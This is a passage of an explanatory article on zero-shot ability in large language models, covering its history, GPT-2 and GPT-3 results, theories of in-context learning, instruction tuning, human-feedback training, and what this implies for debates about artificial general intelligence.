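# Zero-shot ability in large language models and progress toward artificial general intelligence

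## What zero-shot ability is and why it is linked to general intelligence

Zero-shot ability is the capacity of a machine-learning system to carry out a task from a description alone, without worked examples or training for that particular task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have far more of it than any earlier software. Someone can ask one of them to translate a contract, find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula, and then write a limerick, and no engineer has to prepare the model for any of these tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system whose abilities are roughly as broad and as strong as a human's, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Nearly all the definitions include some kind of breadth, so people who argue about how close AI has come to AGI often cite zero-shot ability.

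### Language models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words "The cat is on the", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a good model gives "mat" a high one. The model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). To produce a paragraph, a model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

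The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives passages from a huge collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that changes the weights again, using selected data such as English sentences paired with their French translations.

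A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but a user can still change the prompt, which is the text the model responds to. The model's output can adapt a great deal to what the prompt contains, and researchers call this in-context learning. The phrase is a little misleading, because the model itself doesn't change and nothing carries over to the next conversation unless someone puts it into the next prompt.

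### Zero, one or a few examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out four ways of getting a language model to do a task, according to how much data about that task each one requires. Here they are for the job of translating "cheese" into French:

| Setting | What the model receives | Do the weights change? |
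|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French: cheese → | No |
| One-shot | Translate English to French: bread → pain, cheese → | No |
| Few-shot | Translate English to French: bread → pain, milk → lait, apple → pomme, cheese → | No |
| Fine-tuning | A separate round of training on thousands of English–French pairs, and afterwards: cheese → | Yes |

The right answer is "fromage" every time. Three examples are enough to show the few-shot form, but Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, about as many as fit in GPT-3's prompt.

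Earlier writers had sometimes used "zero-shot" for all three prompting methods, because none of them changes the model's weights. Brown and colleagues reserved it for prompts without any examples, and most later work follows them. They also chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a task on the spot or recognises one that it met in training. The "zero" refers only to examples in the prompt. The pretraining data can still contain examples of the task, since many web pages, for instance, have French and English side by side. A zero-shot success can therefore be anything from real generalization to the recall of something very familiar.

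A task can also be hard to understand from a description alone. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves both people and machines unsure which columns to include. They call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in such cases. But for a plain request, such as translating "cheese", zero-shot is the closest of the four settings to how people ordinarily give each other work.

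### From unseen categories to unseen tasks

The idea of zero-shot ability is older than large language models and was originally narrower. An ordinary image classifier can only answer with categories for which it had labelled pictures in training. If those pictures include horses and tigers but no zebras, it cannot answer "zebra". A system that is also told that a zebra looks like a striped horse can do so by detecting the shape and the stripes separately and combining them. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) motivated this approach by pointing out that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and that image collections cover very few of them.

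*Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) formalized the method and seems to be where the name "zero-shot learning" first appeared. Its classifier, H = L(S(x)), has two stages. The function S turns a raw input x, such as a photograph, into a list of properties, and L finds the category whose listed properties match best. With five yes-or-no properties (furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous, slow-moving), the list for a dog is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The system can recognize dogs without training on pictures of them, provided that S has learned from other animals to detect fur and tails and that someone has entered the dog's properties in the table.

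The researchers tested this on brain scans from nine people, recorded while each person thought about 60 concrete nouns, such as "bear" and "truck". They trained the system on the scans for 58 of the words, gave it a scan for one of the two missing words, and had it choose between the two. It was right 80.9% of the time on average when the properties came from people's answers to 218 questions (is it manmade? can you hold it?), and 69.7% when they came from statistics on which words occur together in text. Both results beat the 50% expected from guessing, but choosing between two words is an easy test. The more important limitation is that only the words were new, since the researchers had trained the system on the same task of matching scans to words.

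In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) tested their method on character recognition and a drug discovery problem. They ended by imagining a more ambitious version, in which an agent receives the specification of a problem before trying to solve it, with few or no examples. "Zero-shot" has since taken on roughly this meaning for language models, where the whole task may be new and not only the category.

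*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's image model CLIP, notes that "zero-shot" in computer vision usually referred to unseen categories of object. It uses the term for unseen datasets instead, as a stand-in for unseen tasks. CLIP was trained to match captions with images. To use it as a classifier, a user writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a crane") and takes the one that CLIP rates as the best fit for the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images, matching a well-known network that had been trained on them. The same method did badly at counting objects in artificial scenes and at classifying satellite images, both of which ordinary people can do.

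In the same work, CLIP given only a description of each category did as well, on average over 20 datasets, as a classifier trained on four labelled images per category using the same image features. The paper suggests this is probably because a photograph contains many things, so a learner with only a few photographs has to guess which one is meant. A description names it, and so for some tasks provides information that a few examples leave out.

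### One dataset per task, or one model for any request

Before about 2020, people normally automated a language task by building a system for it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the GPT-2 paper, describes the usual steps as collecting a dataset of correct behaviour, training a system to imitate it, and testing the system on further examples from the same source. A company that wanted to translate its customers' complaints, sort them by topic and summarise them needed a dataset and a trained system for each job. Pretraining had begun to reduce this work, since one pretrained model could be the starting point for all three jobs. But each job still needed its own fine-tuning, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

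This approach was expensive, and a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can also learn accidental patterns in it, so that it scores at a human level on that dataset's test but does much worse at the same task on other data. Radford and colleagues called models trained this way "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists".

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" uses probability to describe the difference between single-task and general systems. A single-task system estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A translation system given "cheese", for example, can only translate it. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the right output for "cheese" is "fromage" if the task is translation, "a food made from milk" if it is definition, and 6 if it is counting letters. Some earlier designs handled this with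 separate components for each task. A language model does not need them, since the task can go into the prompt in ordinary words, next to the input.

By 2025 engineers could take zero-shot ability for granted. *SemBench* (2025), a benchmark for database systems that use language models to answer queries, briefly notes as background that early models required fine-tuning for specific tasks, while recent ones can work from a description of the task, often better with a few examples added.

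### What "general intelligence" might mean

Definitions of AGI fall into three broad groups. Some are based on economic performance, such as the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others are based on how many kinds of task a system can do and how well. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define a "competent" AGI as one that matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The third group is based on how little experience a system needs to become good at something new, and includes the definition by the AI researcher François Chollet that Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) quote in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*.

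Zero-shot ability is most relevant to definitions of general intelligence based on breadth. It is less relevant to an economic definition, because a model can attempt every job in an office but do most of them too badly to be worth paying for. It may even be misleading under a definition based on learning efficiency, because a model pretrained on much of the public web can do many tasks on request without having learned any of them quickly.

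### Two claims about zero-shot ability

The evidence claim is that zero-shot breadth is itself a degree of general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), made the case early. They listed five respects in which language models were already general: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of data they handle, the languages they work in, and "instructability", by which they meant the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. They gave most weight to the last. Earlier systems, even those trained on many tasks at once, could do only what their engineers had planned for, whereas a model that works from the prompt can in principle attempt anything that someone can describe. One of their examples was a request for "equiantonyms", a word they defined in the prompt itself as pairs of opposites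 with the same number of letters. Others have since reached similar conclusions, among them the writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, and four academics whose commentary in *Nature* is the subject of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Morris and colleagues accept that generality is essential to AGI but reply that it has to come with performance. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general enough. When a person does very well on a hard exam, we infer a good deal about what else that person can do. Perez-Cruz and Shin, of the Bank for International Settlements, doubt that the same inference holds for a language model. Much of the dispute over the evidence claim is about how much we can infer from success at one described task about the next, untested one.

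The acceleration claim is that zero-shot ability speeds up further progress toward AGI, whatever we call the models that have it now. This could happen in three main ways. A model that follows arbitrary instructions can help train its successors, for instance by writing or grading their training examples. It can do some of the research, including the programming. And because one product serves so many purposes, it can attract many users, whose payments help fund larger models and whose numbers attract investors. Morris and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that acquiring the capability to learn new skills may accelerate progress. They offer no measurements to support it, and learning a skill is more than performing a task once on request.

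Zero-shot ability could speed up AI development without being evidence of general intelligence, and it could be evidence of general intelligence without speeding up development. For example, a laboratory might want to pick out the most clearly written of a hundred million web pages to pretrain its next model. In the past it would have paid people to grade several thousand pages and trained a classifier on their grades. With a zero-shot model, an engineer can write a paragraph about what makes a page clear and start the job the same afternoon. If the model can do this only because its pretraining data was full of marking guides and style manuals, and it fails at tasks without such precedents, its success is poor evidence of general intelligence. The laboratory would still have saved weeks of work and would probably get a better next model. Conversely, a model that could handle wholly unfamiliar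 tasks but cost more per page than a human grader would be evidence of general intelligence, but it would not speed up this project.

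## How predicting text teaches a model to do many tasks

During pretraining, a language model's only objective is to predict the next token. Its developers don't specify tasks such as translation or summarising, but the model learns them because its training text contains many examples. Learning to translate, for instance, helps it predict the French half of a bilingual web page.

### How a text can state its own task

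A language model assigns a probability to a whole text x by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each one given all the tokens before it. If the tokens are s₁, s₂ and so on, then

p(x) = ∏ p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where ∏ means multiplying over every position n. This is a basic rule of probability and holds for any text at all. It matters for zero-shot ability because some texts state a task. Take the line "translate to French: cheese, fromage", and for simplicity treat each of its three parts as a single token. Its probability is

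p(translate to French) × p(cheese | translate to French) × p(fromage | translate to French, cheese)

The last factor is p(output | input, task), which a general system has to estimate. Other researchers had already trained one model on ten tasks at once by writing every example as a sequence of task, input and output, and scoring only the output. Radford and colleagues argued that because pretraining scores every token, including the output tokens, a model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would also predict the outputs as well as possible, even though nobody had marked which words were outputs.

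That argument assumes a perfect predictor, and real models fall well short of one. In preliminary experiments on tidy sequences like the line above, sufficiently large models learned several tasks together, but much more slowly than with direct training on the tasks. A likely reason is that pretraining weights all tokens equally, so an error on "fromage" counts no more than an error on the comma before it. Brown and colleagues raise this equal weighting as a limitation.

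Web pages are much messier than these sequences. In GPT-2's training data, Radford and colleagues found passing remarks that translate between English and French. One page quotes a man named Burr, who hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French, as "parfum". Another explains that "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" means "Patented without government warranty". To predict "parfum", a model has to connect it with "perfume" and have learned that "in French" signals a translation. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would start to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

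### GPT-2 and GPT-3

To test the idea, Radford and colleagues collected pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had upvoted, reasoning that somebody had found them worth reading. This gave them slightly over 8 million documents. They trained models of four sizes on the collection, from 117 million weights to 1.5 billion, and tried them on standard tests without fine-tuning. The largest model was GPT-2. The scores below run from 0 to 100. F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap with answers that people wrote.

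| Test | Examples in the prompt? | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | Only earlier turns of the same conversation | 55 F1 | 89 for humans |
| Summaries of news articles | No | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| English to French | Yes | 5 BLEU | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
| French to English | Yes | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
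| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Yes | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

The CoQA result attracted the most interest. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the 127,000 question–answer pairs on which those systems had trained. Some of its success came from crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. Its translations were poor, but its ability to translate at all was surprising because the researchers had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in a 40-gigabyte collection. The prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples, so those results are few-shot by the later definition.

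The summarising test is the cleanest zero-shot case of the five. The researchers put "TL;DR:" after each article, short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often write before a summary. GPT-2 scored 21.4 with this hint and 15.0 without it. Its summaries were barely better than random sentences, but the hint made the model attempt a summary instead of continuing the article.

GPT-3 used much the same method with 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It scored 81.5 zero-shot on CoQA, and adding examples to the prompt raised that only to 85.0. On TriviaQA, where it had to answer trivia questions from memory, it got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more, which was as good as any fine-tuned model under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models and averaged the results over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy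 rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They read this difference as a possible sign that larger models make better use of what is in the prompt, though they warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Size did not help on every task, and even with examples GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another.

### A prompt as evidence about a hidden task

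The best-known theory of why a prompt changes the predictions so much comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Every document, on their account, has a hidden "concept", roughly its kind or its task, and predicting the document well requires working out what the concept is. A prompt then acts as evidence about the concept. In a simplified form, with a list of possible tasks, the prediction is an average over all of them:

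p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Suppose that the training data contains only two kinds of page, ordinary English prose (90% of pages) and English–French word lists (10%). The prompt is "Translate English to French: cheese →". Suppose too that the probability of such a line is 0.001 on a page of prose and 0.2 on a word list. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence and divides by the total:

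p(word list | prompt) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.02 / 0.0209 ≈ 0.96

The prompt changes the odds from 9 to 1 against a word list to about 22 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 0.96. If "fromage" comes next with probability 0.8 on a word list and practically never in prose, the model should give it a probability of about 0.77. Adding "bread → pain" to the prompt, if that is also 200 times likelier on a word list, would raise the probability of a word list above 0.999. In this account, descriptions and examples are both evidence about which task is under way.

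Xie and colleagues mainly studied prompts that contain examples, such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", where the right continuation is "Polish". Such prompts are unusual text, because a biography usually goes on from nationality to occupation, not to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the predictions still become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows. One assumption is that each example adds more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. Another is that the task is one of those in the pretraining data.

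They then trained small models on an artificial language with five hidden concepts, and these models did learn from examples in the prompt. Models trained on a single concept or on text with random transitions did not. Accuracy also did not improve when the prompts used concepts outside the original five. If full-sized language models worked only in this way, zero-shot ability would amount to looking up tasks in a very large catalogue, and would give the evidence claim only weak support.

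In some versions of the language, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and it recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues guess that the unnatural format of the examples is a distraction at first. GPT-3 shows the same dip on some datasets, so a prompt with no examples can sometimes work better than one with a few.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a model's approximate Bayesian inference as "amortized." Pretraining uses a lot of computation to find a procedure that gives roughly the right answers, and the model reuses that procedure on each new prompt instead of explicitly solving Bayes' rule. According to the review of earlier work in *Learning Source Structure* (2026), capable models follow Bayesian predictions closely across many families of mathematical functions, but depart from them outside the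 families in their training data.

### Selecting a known task or learning a new one

Brown and colleagues leave open whether a prompt teaches a model a new task or selects one it already knows. They describe a spectrum from tasks that appeared in training in exactly the same form, to tasks that appeared in a different format, to tasks that are entirely new to the model. They think translation must be learned during pretraining, while unscrambling words or using a made-up word after reading its definition is more likely to be learned from the prompt. They add that it is unclear even what humans learn from scratch.

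Later researchers have made the question more precise by using small models, whose training tasks they can count. In one experiment from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), every training text is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of colours. A model can predict the next ball in two ways. It can infer which of the D urns is probably in use and predict from that urn's mix, or it can count the colours so far and predict in proportion. The researchers call these the memorizing and generalizing strategies. Only the generalizing strategy works for an urn that was not used in training.

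The models memorized when trained on few urns and generalized when trained on many. With numbers in between, they often generalized first and then drifted toward memorizing as training went on. The same pattern appeared in two other kinds of problem. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Memorizing fits the training data better, but it is more complicated when there are many urns, and training favours simple solutions until there is enough data to justify a complicated one. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights.

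A sufficiently varied set of training tasks can therefore push a model beyond merely cataloguing those tasks, toward a method that also works on unfamiliar ones. However, the unfamiliar urns came from the same source as the familiar ones, and it is hard to say what D would be for the web.

### What researchers find inside models

A model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, and components called attention heads update this list with information from other tokens. Researchers can record these numbers and change them during a run to test whether the model represents a task internally.

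In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads that carry information about the task shown in a prompt. For the task of giving opposites, they ran a model on prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. If this made the correct answer much more probable, that head was carrying information about the task. They added up the recorded averages of the most influential heads to get a single list of numbers, which they called a function vector.

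Todd and colleagues added this vector to the model's activations while it processed a single word, with no examples or instructions. Averaged over six simple tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so the vector switched on an ability the model already had. This looks more like selecting a task than learning one, at least for tasks as simple as giving opposites and capital cities.

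Other researchers extract "task vectors" from a token's activations as a whole, without first picking out particular heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this difference. The two methods seem to find similar things. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), both kinds of vector worked mainly at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer.

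All these vectors came from examples, but a zero-shot prompt has only a description. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, therefore extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", for about 50 tasks. These vectors also raised accuracy on bare words, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples, only 7 were the same in two models with 3 billion weights, and only 4 in two models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, although in some models doubling a single vector did about as well.

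Xie's account treats descriptions and examples as interchangeable evidence. That may describe models' behavior well, but Davidson's results suggest that models use largely separate mechanisms for the two, and that the mechanism for examples develops first. Vectors from examples worked in base models, which have had only pretraining, while vectors from instructions worked much better after further training to follow instructions. Even so, the instruction vector from an instruction-trained model substantially improved three of the base models, so those models must already have been able to do the tasks. It had almost no effect on the smaller Llama models, or made them slightly worse.

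*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for recognizing a task and for learning it. Without the recognition heads, a model becomes worse at giving the kind of answer the task calls for, while removing the learning heads mostly leads to more wrong answers.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both processes in a single small model trained on rolls of loaded dice. For dice from its training data, the model's activations were a weighted average of known directions, one for each die, with weights close to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. For new dice, the model used the frequencies in the prompt, which it encoded in nearly perpendicular directions. These extra directions appeared only when the training data contained enough different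 dice.

Full-sized models show signs of Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian theory to them. Yan and colleagues ran a related test on the personas a language model can adopt, and found that the weight a chat model gave each persona shifted with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The clearest evidence that a model can also learn an unseen task still comes from dice and other artificial problems.

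### Combining familiar parts into new tasks

Many requests are new only in how they combine familiar elements. Someone might ask for the terms of a lease as a limerick in French, and a model's training text may contain thousands of examples each of leases, limericks and French but none that combines all three. A thousand skills make nearly 500,000 pairs, far more than anyone could cover with purpose-built datasets. If models can combine what they have learned, much of their zero-shot ability would require no new learning but would still go well beyond recall.

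In 2021, Xie and colleagues found that their own models failed on unseen concepts. They suggested that a model might get around this by learning general operations, such as copying and reordering, and then applying them to content it had never seen paired with those operations. Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors gives this idea some support. They added together the vectors for simple tasks and, to some extent, obtained vectors for a more complex task that combined them.

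The 2026 theory from Yan and colleagues describes a limit on blending known tasks. If new tasks can vary in many more ways than the directions for known tasks can express, a model that stays close to those directions cannot predict all of the new tasks accurately. It has to represent something else about the prompt, as the dice model did with its frequencies. The theorem applies to blends such as a mixture of two loaded dice, and does not rule out combining tasks by doing one and then another.

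Models can also combine a known rule with unfamiliar content. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied how a network learns to do this. Their models saw an example such as "ball moon ball" and then had to complete "cup tree". The answer is "cup", because the third word repeats the first. After "ball moon moon", the answer would be "tree". A model could solve such puzzles using statistics about particular words, or it could form an internal marker for "same as the first word" that works with any words. To find out which, Li and Webb replaced the part of the activations that represented one rule with the part that represented the other, without changing the words, and counted how often the answer switched.

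The results depended heavily on the variety of the training data. Almost no answers flipped with 200 different training examples, while all of them did with 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 words, 5% of answers flipped when there were two rules and 95% when there were ten. The type of network mattered much less. Even a simple network without attention heads reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. Li and Webb's models reproduced only part of what researchers had found in large language models, which use further attention heads to apply a rule after inferring it. Still, as with the urns, variety helped a model learn a solution that also works on new material.

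Factual knowledge seems to combine less freely with different tasks. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of a model with 7 billion weights. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If a model kept its facts in one place, a fact it could use in one format should be available in every other format it could handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the cases they could check, and in 50.3% for a model with 32 billion weights. They counted a model as able to handle a format if it got just a quarter of the facts right, so some of these failures may come from weakness at the format itself. But they also found small sets of components in other models whose removal damaged a fact in one format and left it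 mostly intact in the rest. A model that succeeds at one described task may therefore fail at another that needs the same fact.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers disagree about whether larger models gain abilities gradually or all at once. If abilities arrive without warning, developers cannot forecast what the next model will do from tests on smaller ones. Those who think abilities emerge suddenly point to tests on which models score near zero until they reach a certain size, then score much higher. Sceptics reply that the jump often comes from the scoring, which can turn steady improvement in the underlying skill into a sudden rise. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, will score about 0.1%. At 80% per token it will score about 11%, and at 95% about 60%.

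In the early OpenAI results, performance mostly improved gradually with model size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the four models in the GPT-2 study scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63% in order of size. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth gains on most of their tasks, across models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than a thousand. There were exceptions, and on the tests that GPT-2 did badly on, the pattern looks more like a threshold. On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than giving the most common answer to each type of question, which scores 1%. Radford and colleagues noted that models begin to beat trivial methods on such tests only once they are large enough.

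Sudden changes do happen inside models during training, and the choice of score cannot explain all of them. Li and Webb cite earlier findings that in-context learning emerges abruptly, together with attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In their own low-variety experiments, models passed 95% accuracy by using word statistics. The flip rate rose sharply only much later in training, as the general rule took over. Accuracy on ordinary test puzzles was already close to its ceiling by then, so it barely reflected the change.

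## How models learn to follow users' own instructions and to reason first

A model with only pretraining can do many tasks, but it often fails to do the one a user asks for. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with more prompts of the same kind, including "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old". This is a sensible prediction, because on a web page such a line could easily belong to a list of essay topics and be followed by another topic. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gives much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

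Users of base models could work around this by adding examples or a cue such as "TL;DR:" to the prompt. Further training makes these tricks mostly unnecessary because the model becomes much more likely to follow a request with an answer than with another request.

### Training on tasks written as instructions

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "instruction tuning" for fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. The researchers took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each to turn its examples into instructions. For instance, film reviews labelled positive or negative became questions such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" Some templates reversed the task, so that the model had to write a review instead. The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights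 on a mixture of the datasets and called it FLAN.

FLAN's developers sorted the datasets into 12 types and held out one type at a time to test whether the model could follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on. Before testing whether a model could judge if one sentence implies another, they removed every dataset of that type from its training, along with the paraphrasing datasets, which are similar. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, because a model could otherwise learn the same task from examples in other datasets.

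FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt, although GPT-3 had more weights. Some of its largest gains were on judging whether one sentence implies another, where GPT-3 had done little better than chance. These counts use whichever template scored best on a separate set of labelled examples, so they slightly overstate FLAN's zero-shot ability. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already resembled pretraining. On seven tests that involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat the same model without instruction tuning on only three.

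Wei and colleagues then varied the training to see what mattered:

- **Number of tasks.** Average performance on three held-out types rose as they added more types to the training mixture, up to the seven they tried, and showed no sign of levelling off. Sentiment analysis was the one type that added almost nothing.
- **Model size.** Instruction tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion weights but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that a small model may use up its whole capacity on the training tasks.
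- **Wording.** Models did much worse on unseen tasks if their training examples had no instructions, or only the name of the dataset. Practice on many tasks was therefore not enough without the instructions.

FLAN is good evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions in general. It is much weaker evidence that a model can do entirely new tasks, because the tasks it was tested on were left out of instruction tuning but may have appeared in pretraining.

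### Training on human preferences

Academic datasets also turned out to be a poor match for what people wanted from a language model. Among the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a short story, while classification and questions about a supplied passage together made up about 6%. There is no answer key for a short story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore used human judgment to train InstructGPT, in three steps:

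1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from the model. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, then adjusted the model's weights.

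Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights beat GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data, then compared both this version and InstructGPT with a model that had been through only the first step above. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with that model, and the FLAN version won 29.8%.

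Most of the judges were contractors whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, which could have inflated its results, but a separate group preferred it at about the same rate. InstructGPT could also summarise code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a question's false premise.

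OpenAI described this training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, noting that it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. That figure makes the interpretation plausible but doesn't prove it. The interpretation also fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that task vectors from an instruction-trained model improved some base models. If OpenAI is right, the breadth cited by supporters of the evidence claim comes mainly from pretraining, and instruction training mostly makes it usable.

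People can also do new tasks from instructions alone. Someone who has read a board game's rules can usually play it, while macaques often need many practice trials to learn even a simple response to a signal. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, proposes that evolution gave humans a bias toward following instructions that works much like instruction tuning. If so, instruction following would be a central part of general intelligence, which would support the claim that zero-shot ability is evidence of progress toward it. But Kumar offers an analogy and some predictions but no experiment, and the same behaviour can come from quite different mechanisms.

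### Tailoring a model to one user

Once a model follows instructions, users can adapt it to their own needs without retraining it. They can write standing instructions, which the software places before every conversation. For example, a teacher might ask for explanations that a 12-year-old could understand. Users can also supply documents by pasting them in or letting a search program pick out the relevant passages. Some products also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations for later use. Finally, a model can use tools by writing a request to a calculator, database or web browser, and the software runs the request and returns the result.

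All four methods change the prompt, so users with different needs can share one set of weights.

Adding information about a task to a prompt does not always help a model, but turning that information into instructions can. Crispino, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) built an agent that looked up web pages about a task and wrote step-by-step instructions for it, which other models received with every question. Across 29 datasets, these instructions improved the scores of three models by 17.8% on average over plain zero-shot prompts. In a smaller test, the researchers gave Llama 2 70B the information about a dataset without the instructions. Its score on addition and subtraction problems fell from 73.2% to 71.6%, whereas the instructions raised it to 79.5%.

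Another option is to generate a separate small model for each user. In *ModelGPT*, Tang, Lv and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which a large language model condenses a user's description or data into one sentence, and a second network converts that sentence into the weights of a small model. On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, ModelGPT needed 350 seconds, compared with 95,870 seconds for fine-tuning the same small model on each task. The scores were close, at 73.4 and 74.4. But the roughly 270-fold speed-up appears to exclude the time spent training the second network, and that training used data from the same tasks.

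The only test on unseen data used photographs of 31 kinds of everyday object. Tang and colleagues trained the system on product pictures from Amazon and photographs taken with a high-quality camera, then gave it a description of some webcam pictures. The model it generated classified 76.2% of the webcam pictures correctly, compared with 90.0% for a model fine-tuned on webcam pictures. The 31 categories were the same throughout, so only the style of the images was new.

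Tang and colleagues present ModelGPT as an approach to AGI, but its generality comes from the large model that interprets the request. Each small model it generates does one task, so a user has to generate another for any other task. A small model may still be the better choice where a large one would be too expensive or private data must stay on the user's computer.

### Sensitivity to wording

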